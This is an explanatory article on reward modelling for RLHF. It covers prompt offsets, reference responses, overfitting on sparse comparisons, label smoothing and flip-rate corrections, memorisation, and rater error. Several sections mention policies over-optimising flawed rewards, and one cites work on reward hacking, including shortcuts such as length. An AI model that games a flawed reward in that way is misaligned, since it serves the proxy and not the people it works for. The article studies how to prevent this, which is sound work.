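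Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two wrong ones, with a score gap of 1 in each pair. After centring, the scores in each pair are 0.5 and −0.5. A threshold of zero would accept the better wrong answer and reject the weaker excellent one. Readers may also wrongly conclude from the centred scores that the comparisons showed the two prompts' answers to be equally good.

### Measuring from a reference response

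A developer can also subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes the offset exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the log-odds that raters prefer the response to the reference.

Wang and colleagues use this to make the log σ transformation well defined. They call a response good if raters would prefer it to the reference. They show that training on log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) rewards each response by the logarithm of its probability of being good. In the example with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, the ideal policy now multiplies the odds of the better response by only 1.01.

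The same approach lets a developer combine reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their summed raw rewards are almost exactly equal, because the second response's high harmlessness reward offsets its low helpfulness reward. Summing the log σ values instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the first response an 81% chance of being good on both counts and the second a 45% chance. This assumes that, for a given response, judgements of the two qualities are independent.

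In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the transformed reward gave larger improvements than the raw reward at every strength of KL penalty tested. Subtracting a reference from the reward would not by itself change the ideal policy, so in theory the extra improvement comes from the transformation's curve, and the reference only sets where that curve bends.

The result then depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before this training and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. Neither reference represents the same quality on every prompt. A refusal is a good answer to a dangerous request but a poor one to a question about the South African president. If nearly all 64 samples are wrong, the 85th percentile may be a wrong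 answer too. Such a reference may suit training, where the aim is to improve on what the model can already do, but it is a poor basis for a single quality threshold. The method also assumes that the reward model scores the reference accurately, which is doubtful for a stock phrase that rarely appears in the comparison data.

Averaging over several reference responses makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) averages the predicted probability that the new response beats each of several references and uses this average, which cannot exceed 1, as the training reward.

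*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) similarly rewards the policy with its win rate against a reference answer, because scalar rewards can be poorly calibrated across prompts and make training unstable. But the paper notes that this creates a difficulty for PPO's value model, because the reward now depends on the reference answer, which the policy isn't given when it generates its own. If the value model is given the reference answer, its inputs no longer match the policy's, but otherwise it lacks an input that the reward depends on.

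### Rating single responses

If raters label single responses as good or bad instead of comparing them, the labels fix the constant, because adding 10 to a response's reward changes the predicted probability that it is good. Wang and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to such labels estimates the log-odds that a response is good. A reward of 0 then means a 50% chance that the response is good, whatever the prompt, and log σ can be applied without a reference response. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise combine models trained on single-item labels, such as whether a summary agrees with its source, without centring the rewards.

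As with the two quality bars described earlier, raters must apply the same standard to every prompt. This is plausible for factual agreement, where the source text supplies the standard. When rating a poem, a rater may take "good" to mean good for a difficult subject, which puts a prompt offset back into the labels. Raters may also differ in their standards. Comparing two answers avoids both problems, which is partly why developers collect comparisons.

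### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could also compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would give information about the differences between offsets. If they connected all the prompts, only one free constant would remain for the whole dataset. In a network, they would also train weights that comparisons within prompts never change, such as a weight on prompt length.

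Sun and colleagues focused more on label quality. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters easily choose the wrong one. If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and raters have a sharpness of 1, about 67.5% of labels favour the better response. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart, because the prompts' average rewards differ as well. If these averages also have a variance of 1, the figure rises to 72.5%. They prove that comparing across prompts improves label quality, or at least doesn't reduce it, for a broad class of reward distributions.

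The researchers tested this with 40,000 simulated labels per run, on responses from six language models. They gave each reward model 500 candidate responses per prompt and measured the quality of the response it chose. Reward models fitted to comparisons across prompts did better than those fitted to comparisons within prompts. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs, the kind developers can normally collect, resembled the pairs of similar quality.

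These experiments do not show that people can compare responses to different prompts, because the labels came from gold reward models, which return a score for any prompt and response. If those models were trained on comparisons within prompts, as is usual, their scores contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and the labels across prompts would partly reflect these offsets. The test would not reveal this, because the offset does not affect which of 500 responses to one prompt scores highest.

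The theorem also assumes that the chance of a correct label depends only on the size of the reward gap, whether the two responses answer the same prompt or different ones. A person asked whether a sonnet is better than a correct tax calculation may be much less reliable than the reward gap implies, or may simply choose the prompt they find more interesting. In that case, the comparisons would still fix the offsets, but the values would reflect the appeal of the prompts as well as the quality of the responses.

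## Why the fit runs to extremes on sparse comparisons

If a dataset compares two responses only once, and nothing else constrains the gap between their rewards, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the other's. No finite gap minimizes the loss, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

In practice, training stops at some finite gap. If each step moves the gap by the full size of the pull, the gap reaches about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The recorded choice determines only the direction of the gap, so its size depends on how long training runs.

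In the next table, the true gap is set to 1, so raters choose the better response 73% of the time. The table compares the loss on the one recorded choice with the average loss on new choices between the same two responses.

| Fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice | Loss on the recorded choice | Loss on new choices, if the rater chose the better response | Loss on new choices, if the rater chose the worse one |
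|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.69 | 7.31 |

Increasing the gap beyond 1 is reward overfitting because it keeps improving the fit to the recorded choice while making predictions worse, even if the rater picked the better response.

Collecting more labels for the same pair doesn't make the estimate finite until two labels disagree. With a true reward gap of 1, two labels agree 61% of the time, five all agree 21% of the time, and ten all agree 4% of the time.

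A network's shared weights limit extreme reward gaps somewhat, because similar pairs constrain each other's gaps. But a scalar head with 4,096 weights can fit any set of labels on 4,096 comparisons perfectly, as long as the differences between the two responses' internal representations are linearly independent across comparisons. Doubling the value of every weight then doubles every gap and lowers the loss further. Most preference datasets have more than 4,096 comparisons, but developers usually train much more of the network than its head, which gives it more capacity to fit them.

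### A thousand comparisons and one

A single label can also mislead the policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

From the thousand comparisons, the fit estimates the gap between options 1 and 2 at about 1, with a standard error of 0.07. From the single comparison, it places option 3 infinitely far below option 1 with probability 0.73 and infinitely far above it with probability 0.27. In the second case, the option with the least evidence gets the highest reward. A KL penalty would not help, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 would not help either.

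Zhu and colleagues prove this. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward's expected loss exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. Raters compare options 1 and 3 exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so the probability of both is at least 0.36 × 0.26, just over 0.09. When both happen, a policy that picks the option with the highest fitted reward earns 0 instead of 1.

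The theorem is consistent with the classical result that maximum likelihood converges to the true rewards as data accumulate. The classical result assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as n grows. In the theorem, the share involving option 3 shrinks, so raters compare option 3 about once on average, however large the dataset.

Preference data for language models has a similar long tail, since new prompts produce new pairs and most pairs get one label. The risk also rises with the number of rarely compared options. If ten options with a true reward of 0 are each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them beats it is 96%.

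The excess loss is unlimited only if training runs to the end. New comparisons rarely involve option 3, so with n = 1,000, a gap of 10 in the wrong direction raises the average loss by only about 0.007. But the policy can make its mistake without an extreme gap, because it chooses option 3 as soon as that option's reward passes option 1's.

### Why developers stop after one pass

The loss on unseen comparisons can rise after the first pass over the data, or epoch. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found this on two datasets of human choices. Accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss on PRISM dropped sharply after each epoch, when training began to repeat the same pairs, which suggests that the model had memorised them.

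Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit of stopping early with the first gradient step. If all rewards start equal, every comparison has equal weight in that step, so each option's reward moves in proportion to its net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost). Suppose option 1 beat option 2 in 731 of their thousand comparisons and lost its only comparison with option 3. The net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, so option 1 ranks first.

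But net wins are a crude measure of quality. Option 3 now ranks far above option 2, although their true rewards are equal. An option that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons would have 100 net wins and outrank one that won 9 of 10, which would have 8.

With a step size of 1 on the average loss, the well-supported gap between options 1 and 2 reaches 0.99 after about ten steps, but the single label does not lift option 3 above option 1 until about step 600. Stopping anywhere in between gives the right winner and nearly the right gap. An epoch consists of many small steps, so this long window probably explains the success of one-epoch training better than the first step alone does.

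### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Pessimistic maximum likelihood lowers each option's fitted reward by an amount that reflects how uncertain it is:

r_pessimistic(a) = r_fitted(a) − λ_a / √n

The factor λ_a comes from the comparison graph and is larger for options that raters have rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues had earlier proved that a policy trained on these lowered rewards approaches the best policy as data grow, provided that raters compare the best option often enough and all fitted rewards stay within fixed bounds.

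The three-option example breaks the second condition, because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite reward leaves it infinite. Zhu and colleagues simulated similar problems with 60 comparisons of 10 or 20 options, using only one random seed. The pessimistic fit overfitted and led to over-optimisation, as the standard fit did. Pessimism is also harder to apply to neural networks, because their rewards may have no bound and the right margin takes a lot of computation to estimate.

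### Changing the labels during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a method, Iterative Data Smoothing, that changes the labels along with the model. Each comparison i has a label y_i, which starts at 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if the rater chose the second. Let gap_i be its reward gap. Each epoch has two updates:

1. Train the reward model's weights θ on the current labels: θ ← θ − α · ∇loss, where the loss for one comparison is −y_i · log σ(gap_i) − (1 − y_i) · log σ(−gap_i).
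2. Move each label towards the model's new prediction: y_i ← (1 − β) · y_i + β · σ(gap_i).

The numbers α and β set the size of the two updates. Suppose β is 0.7 and a pair has a single label of 1. If the first epoch widens the gap only to 0.2, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.55. The label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.685, and the gap that best fits it is 0.78 instead of infinity. If the gap hardly changes in the next epoch, the label falls to 0.59 and the best-fitting gap to 0.37.

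By contrast, suppose a pair has a thousand labels, 731 of them 1, and the first epoch brings the gap to 1, where the model predicts 73%. The labels of 1 fall to 0.81 and the labels of 0 rise to 0.51, but the average of all thousand labels is still 0.73, so the best gap is still 1.

Zhu and colleagues analyse the method by replacing its two updates with a pair of differential equations for one gap and one label. They prove that the predicted probability comes close to the observed frequency if training lasts long enough for the gap to settle but stops before the label moves much. However, the equations' only resting point is a gap of zero and a label of one half, so well-supported gaps are accurate only for a time, and the result depends on when the developer stops training.

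The equations don't quite match the algorithm. They use y as the target for comparisons that the first option won and 1 − y for those it lost, so when y moves towards the model's prediction, the target for the losses moves towards the opposite prediction. The algorithm's second update instead moves both kinds of label towards the same prediction. Taken literally, that update stops changing anything once every label equals the prediction for its pair. This can happen at many different points, and the step sizes determine which one training reaches. For example, if a single comparison moves the gap at a tenth of the rate at which labels move, a pair with one label settles at a gap of 0.05, while a pair with a thousand labels, 73% of them for the first option, settles at 0.95. On this reading, training can run until it converges, but the developer still chooses the amount of shrinkage.

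Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. The true rewards are a stationary point of this version, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments. They suggest that such guarantees, which assume unlimited data, may be a poor guide to how a model with many parameters behaves when comparisons are few.

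### The test with a gold reward model

In a test on language data, Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, drawing each label at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

The standard fit began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the test loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. For each method, the researchers kept the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss and used it to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. The gold score declined after a few thousand steps with the standard reward but kept rising with the smoothed reward. On a second dataset of summaries, the standard fit lost little test accuracy, but the policies still differed significantly in gold score.

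The policy comparison is the stronger evidence, because the standard fit did worse even with early stopping. The smooth loss curves are harder to interpret because the researchers restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which would itself help keep the loss from rising. They also set β to 0.7, so labels moved most of the way to the model's predictions after one epoch, whereas the theorem about well-supported pairs assumes that labels barely move.

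The gold model's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so random variation is the only source of wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting, as it would if raters made systematic errors.

### Where the gaps grow inside the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause inside the network. A reward is the norm (length) of the head's weight vector, multiplied by the norm of the internal summary (the hidden state) and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments, the norm of the head's weights started at about 1 and stayed there, so the gaps between rewards could grow only through changes in the hidden states. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the distance between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout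 a single epoch and varied increasingly between pairs.

Hong and colleagues conclude that an excessive spread in hidden-state norms is the main reason reward models fail on new data. This is compatible with the account in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, since the loss keeps falling as reward gaps grow, and a wider spread in norms is one way for the network to produce larger gaps. Whether the norms themselves cause the failure is less clear. The norms they plot for Llama-3.2 3B range only from about 91 to 93. If the angle between the hidden state and the reward head's weight vector is fixed, a 2% change in the norm changes the reward by 2%, so most of the variation in reward would have to come from the angle.

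Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for each batch of comparisons:

λ · (average reward of all responses in the batch)²

As written, this penalty does not limit the gap, because it pushes every reward in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. A pair with rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty pulls each reward back in proportion to its own size, but that describes a penalty on the sum of squared rewards. Such a penalty would limit the gap. Adding 0.01 times the sum of squares to the loss on a single comparison, for example, would stop the gap at about 3.4. The penalty as written could still change what the network learns through the shared weights, but the paper's explanation does not show how.

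The experiments are more informative than the derivation. Hong and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard and trained on 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from 17 language models. They tested on both familiar and new prompts, with responses from either those 17 models or four others.

Reward models generalised less well to new response models than to new prompts. The rankings of one standard reward model agreed with ArmoRM's at a Kendall's τ of 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar models, and 0.587 when unfamiliar models answered. Kendall's τ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Sum-to-zero regularisation gave the best agreement in all four tests, and its advantage grew with model size.

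They also tried three other losses:

- A hinge loss, which stops pulling once the gap reaches a set size, sometimes beat the standard fit on responses from unfamiliar models.
- A loss that pushes chosen and rejected rewards further apart did consistently worse than the standard fit.
- A loss that divides each gap by the combined size of the two rewards did worst of all relative to expectations, since it removes the effect of norms yet underperformed in every test.

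The first two results support the view that letting the gaps grow without limit does harm. The third suggests that the size of a reward carries useful information, since dividing by it caps the predicted probability of any choice at 80%.

In a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 high-quality synthetic comparisons. They evaluated them on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ only subtly:

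| Penalty strength λ | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The standard model did slightly worse than chance on hard pairs. Regularisation raised accuracy there by up to 8 percentage points but lowered it on easy pairs by almost as much, so overall accuracy did not change. This may still be a good trade, because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted a policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it.

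They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each reward, using λ = 0.001. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses and the score corrects for length, the win rate was 9.02% with the regularised reward and 8.41% with the standard one. Average response length differed much more, at 1,337 with the regularised reward and 2,180 with the standard one. But the standard reward model was a public checkpoint trained by other researchers, so differences in training may explain part of these gaps.

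### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation directly. They trained a reward model 25 times on each of their two datasets, leaving out each person's comparisons in 5 of the runs. A pair's memorisation score is the average predicted probability of the recorded choice when the pair was included in training, minus the average when it was left out. If those averages are 90% and 40%, the score is 0.5.

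Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features of the pairs that predicted these scores, and the strength of the rater's preference was one of the best predictors. Models fitted pairs with a strong preference very closely when trained on them, but predicted them little better than other pairs when they were left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn obvious cases as general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. They attribute the pattern to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the model widens the reward gap on pairs it already gets right. On PRISM, however, they had built the raters' preference strengths into the loss, which could have produced part of the pattern. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where they had not done this.

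Reward models also memorised traces of how researchers built the datasets. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models and memorised the cases where a rater had preferred a response from a weaker one. In Community Alignment, they memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

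The researchers deliberately trained for three epochs, so a typical one-epoch model would probably memorise less. They held each pair out only five times, which makes the individual scores noisy, and the analysis is correlational. The main runs used a 1-billion-parameter model, but a smaller set of runs with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. All the models had the centring penalty from *Helping or Herding?*, so fixing the offset did not prevent memorisation.

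### Shortcuts that many comparisons support

Some false patterns rest on more than one label. One kind is a shortcut, a feature that predicts raters' choices in the training data without making a response better. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases as common examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes the problem to limited data, which cannot distinguish the true reward function from wrong ones that predict the same choices. More comparisons help only if they include cases where the shortcut favors the worse response.

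Verhoeven and colleagues found the expected pattern in their memorisation scores. Models relied on length and compliance with the request to judge pairs left out of training. They had to memorise exceptions, such as very short answers and refusals that raters had preferred.

Stopping early can make a model rely more on such shortcuts. Suppose a reward model has two features, length and correctness. In 1,000 comparisons, raters choose the longer response 600 times, which gives length 200 net wins. The responses differ in correctness in only 50 comparisons, and raters choose the correct one in 48 of them, which gives correctness 46 net wins. After one gradient step from zero, the weight on length is more than four times the weight on correctness. If the two features are unrelated, training to convergence gives weights of roughly 0.4 for length and 3.2 for correctness. But the extra training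 also lets the model fit isolated wrong labels.

Ties offer more direct evidence against a shortcut. If a rater judges a long and a short response equally good, the pair can be labeled one half. The loss on that pair is then lowest when the two rewards are equal, which discourages the model from rewarding length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses tied pairs by how much each would change the model's reliance on features like length. This requires data in which raters could record ties, so forced-choice comparisons can't be used.

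## What rater errors do to the fitted reward

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, researchers and raters agreed on only 63% of pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from the same dataset. Their choices matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

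Other datasets show similar rates. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects figures from earlier work. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, 19–37% of people's choices differed from the reference judgement. Reward models and AI judges differed from reference labels at rates mostly between 20% and 40%.

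The rate at which raters agree doesn't determine how often they make errors. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs. Every pair could have an obviously better response, with each rater pressing the wrong button 24% of the time. Or the raters could make no errors, but every pair could be fairly close, with a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1.1. Lasting differences in what raters want would also lower agreement.

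Asking the same rater twice comes closer to measuring error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two datasets of ratings on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is. When the same person scored two prompts with equivalent meanings, the two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In PRISM, where people rate responses, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

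In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found a score difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) in their main analysis, but in 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix that used the same similarity threshold. They matched pairs by their prompts, so the larger count may include different responses that deserved different scores. Unstable scores also don't necessarily produce wrong comparisons, because a rater who scores everything 20 points lower one day still ranks the responses in the same order.

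Wu also tested how firmly people hold their choices. In 4 of each participant's 20 trials, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. Because the swap came after the choice, and participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, the result is stronger evidence that people hold their choices weakly than that they choose wrongly.

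### Random flips shrink the gaps

The simplest model of error is a random flip. Suppose that a rater records the opposite of their real choice with probability e, whatever the prompt and responses. Let d be the true reward gap in favour of the first response. The first response then wins if the rater prefers it and records this correctly, or prefers the second and slips:

(1 − e) · σ(d) + e · (1 − σ(d)) = e + (1 − 2e) · σ(d)

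With unlimited labels for one pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of this observed rate. If e is 0.2 and the true gap is 2, then σ(d) is 88.1%, the observed rate is 72.8% and the fitted gap is 0.99. The observed rate cannot exceed 80% when e is 0.2, however large the true gap is, so the fitted gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

| True gap | Observed rate with 20% flips | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap |
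|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 1.39 | 17% |

Flips don't change the order of the responses when the flip rate e is below one half, because the better response still wins most comparisons. With unlimited data, best-of-n would therefore make the same choice. With limited data, the order is harder to detect. Flips multiply small reward gaps by 1 − 2e, so detecting them takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is about 3 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

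The KL-penalised policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, so flips weaken its preference for better responses. At β = 0.5, a true gap of 2 should multiply the odds of the better response by 55, but the fitted gap of 0.99 multiplies them by only 7. Halving β corrects the effect of this gap, but a true gap of 4 then has the effect of a gap of only 2.6. Lower rater sharpness, however, shrinks all gaps by the same factor, so a single change to β can correct for it.

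When some choices are flipped, the data also no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose response A's reward is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. With 20% flips, the observed rates imply a gap of 0.99 for each neighbouring pair but only 1.32 between A and C, although the two smaller gaps add up to 1.97. A reward model that gives each response one score cannot match all three gaps. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the fitted gaps are 0.79 for each neighbouring pair and 1.58 between A and C. The limit of 1.39 therefore applies only when a pair's own comparisons determine its gap.

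### Shared errors can reverse the order

Real errors often depend on the responses. Suppose one answer is correct and another is fluent but wrong. Half the raters check the facts and prefer the correct answer with a gap of 1, so they choose it 73.1% of the time. The other half cannot check and prefer the fluent answer with a gap of 2, so they choose the correct one only 11.9% of the time. The correct answer wins 42.5% of all comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.30 lower than the fluent answer's.

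More labels from the same raters make this mistake look more certain. After a thousand comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, so the gap of −0.30 is clearly below zero. At least 62% of the raters would have to check the facts for the correct answer to get the higher reward.

An average error rate can hide such pairs. If the fact-checkers' preference is the true one, this pair has a flip rate of 66%. If one pair in ten is like this and the rest have a flip rate of 15%, the dataset's average is about 20%. Someone who applied the formula for random flips to that average would wrongly conclude that the errors don't reverse the order of any pair.

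*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, blames this kind of error for reward models that put too much weight on length or agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to judge correctness rely instead on features they can see.

Working conditions could also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. Suppose rested raters choose a measured reply over an effusive one 60% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If strained raters supply two thirds of the labels, the measured reply wins only 47% of comparisons. Averaging will not remove this shift, even if the labels are statistically independent.

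Correlated errors also make labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If every two labels have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 of them is about as precise as averaging 9 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have not yet measured the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking.

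### What injected errors do to a policy

Researchers can measure the damage from rater errors by adding errors to a dataset and training on it. Gao and colleagues tested this on summarisation and dialogue, using an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter language model. They corrupted the labels, trained the language model on them with direct preference optimisation, and counted how often the gold reward model scored its new responses higher than those of the starting model.

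Below 30% errors, each 10-percentage-point increase in errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors but did harm at 50%. The steeper decline is roughly as expected, since the number of comparisons needed to detect a small gap quadruples between 40% and 45% errors.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: random flips, Bradley-Terry choices with low sharpness, and random noise added to the gold reward. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But raters who reward fluency over truth systematically favour a recognisable kind of bad response. None of the three errors does this, so the conclusion may not extend to errors that raters share.

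Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels and trained two reward models on them. The average reward gap halved at 16% swaps for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Under the flip formula, small gaps halve at 25% swaps, which is between the two results. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swaps, and Wu warns that developers who track only accuracy would miss the corruption. The formula predicts that accuracy will stay stable while gaps shrink, because accuracy depends only on the order of the two rewards, which random flips preserve.

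Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices by the model trained on unswapped labels, which served as the gold standard. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels increased, and disappeared at 50%. Each reward model's own top score kept rising with the number of responses, as would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 2. Reward was also more strongly correlated with length in the model trained on 50% swaps (0.39) than in the model trained on unswapped labels (0.16).

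In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their reward gap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing more to the learning. The result is still surprising, because labels that contradict a large gap produce the largest gradients in the Bradley-Terry loss. If it holds up, it is bad news, since raters are probably least reliable on close pairs.

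### Correcting the loss

If developers know the flip rate e, they can put the flip formula into the loss. For a gap in favour of the recorded choice,

loss = −log(e + (1 − 2e) · σ(gap))

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive an equivalent version:

loss = −log((e^gap + a) / (e^gap + 1)), where a = e / (1 − e)

In e^gap, e is the mathematical constant, not the flip rate. The two losses differ only by a constant, so the same gap minimizes both. For the pair with a true gap of 2 and an observed rate of 72.8%, that gap is 2.

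The correction also changes how hard each label pulls on the gap during training:

| Gap in favour of the recorded choice | Pull under the standard loss | Pull under the corrected loss, with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Labels that contradict a confident prediction now have little effect. This keeps the model from fitting raters' mistakes, but if the model becomes confident in a wrong prediction early in training, correct labels will do little to change it.

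The labels for a single pair do not determine the flip rate e. If raters choose the first response 73% of the time, the flip rate could be 0 with a gap of 1, or 20% with a gap of about 2. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a as a setting to tune. They prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but their framework assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain, so only its direction has to be recovered.

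If true preferences are probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model, overestimating the rate at which raters flip labels inflates the fitted reward gaps. Suppose raters flip no labels and the true gap is 1, so about 27% of comparisons favor the other response. Assuming a 20% flip rate doubles the gap. Assuming 27% makes it infinite, because the correction then treats all the comparisons favoring the other response as mistakes. A developer who sets the assumed rate too high can therefore erase a minority view.

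The correction does not help when raters share the same error. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, assuming 20% flips changes the gap from −0.30 to −0.51, which favors the wrong answer even more. The correction also doesn't prevent extreme gaps on sparse data. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, a pair has no finite best gap if one response wins at least 80% of the comparisons. Under the standard loss, this happens only if one response wins every comparison.

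Label smoothing, an older method, works in the opposite direction. It trains the model as if each recorded choice had only, say, an 80% chance of being right and the opposite choice a 20% chance:

| Loss | Best gap for a single label | Best gap at an observed rate of 72.8% (true gap 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Infinite | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing at 20% | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| Corrected for 20% flips | Infinite | 2.00 |

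Label smoothing limits overfitting to isolated labels but adds to the shrinkage that flips already cause. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of label-smoothed direct preference optimisation fell from 63.5% to 55.3% when 40% of the labels were flipped. rDPO removes the bias from flips by subtracting a multiple of the loss for the opposite label, but it needs an accurate estimate of the flip rate e.

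### Estimating labels and rater reliability together

A dataset that records who gave each label, with several raters per pair, allows developers to estimate a separate error rate for each rater. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. They assume that every pair has one true label (first response better, second better or tie), which nobody observes. The estimation goes back and forth between labels and raters:

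1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they record each label when a given label is true. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label from the votes and the confusion matrices.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

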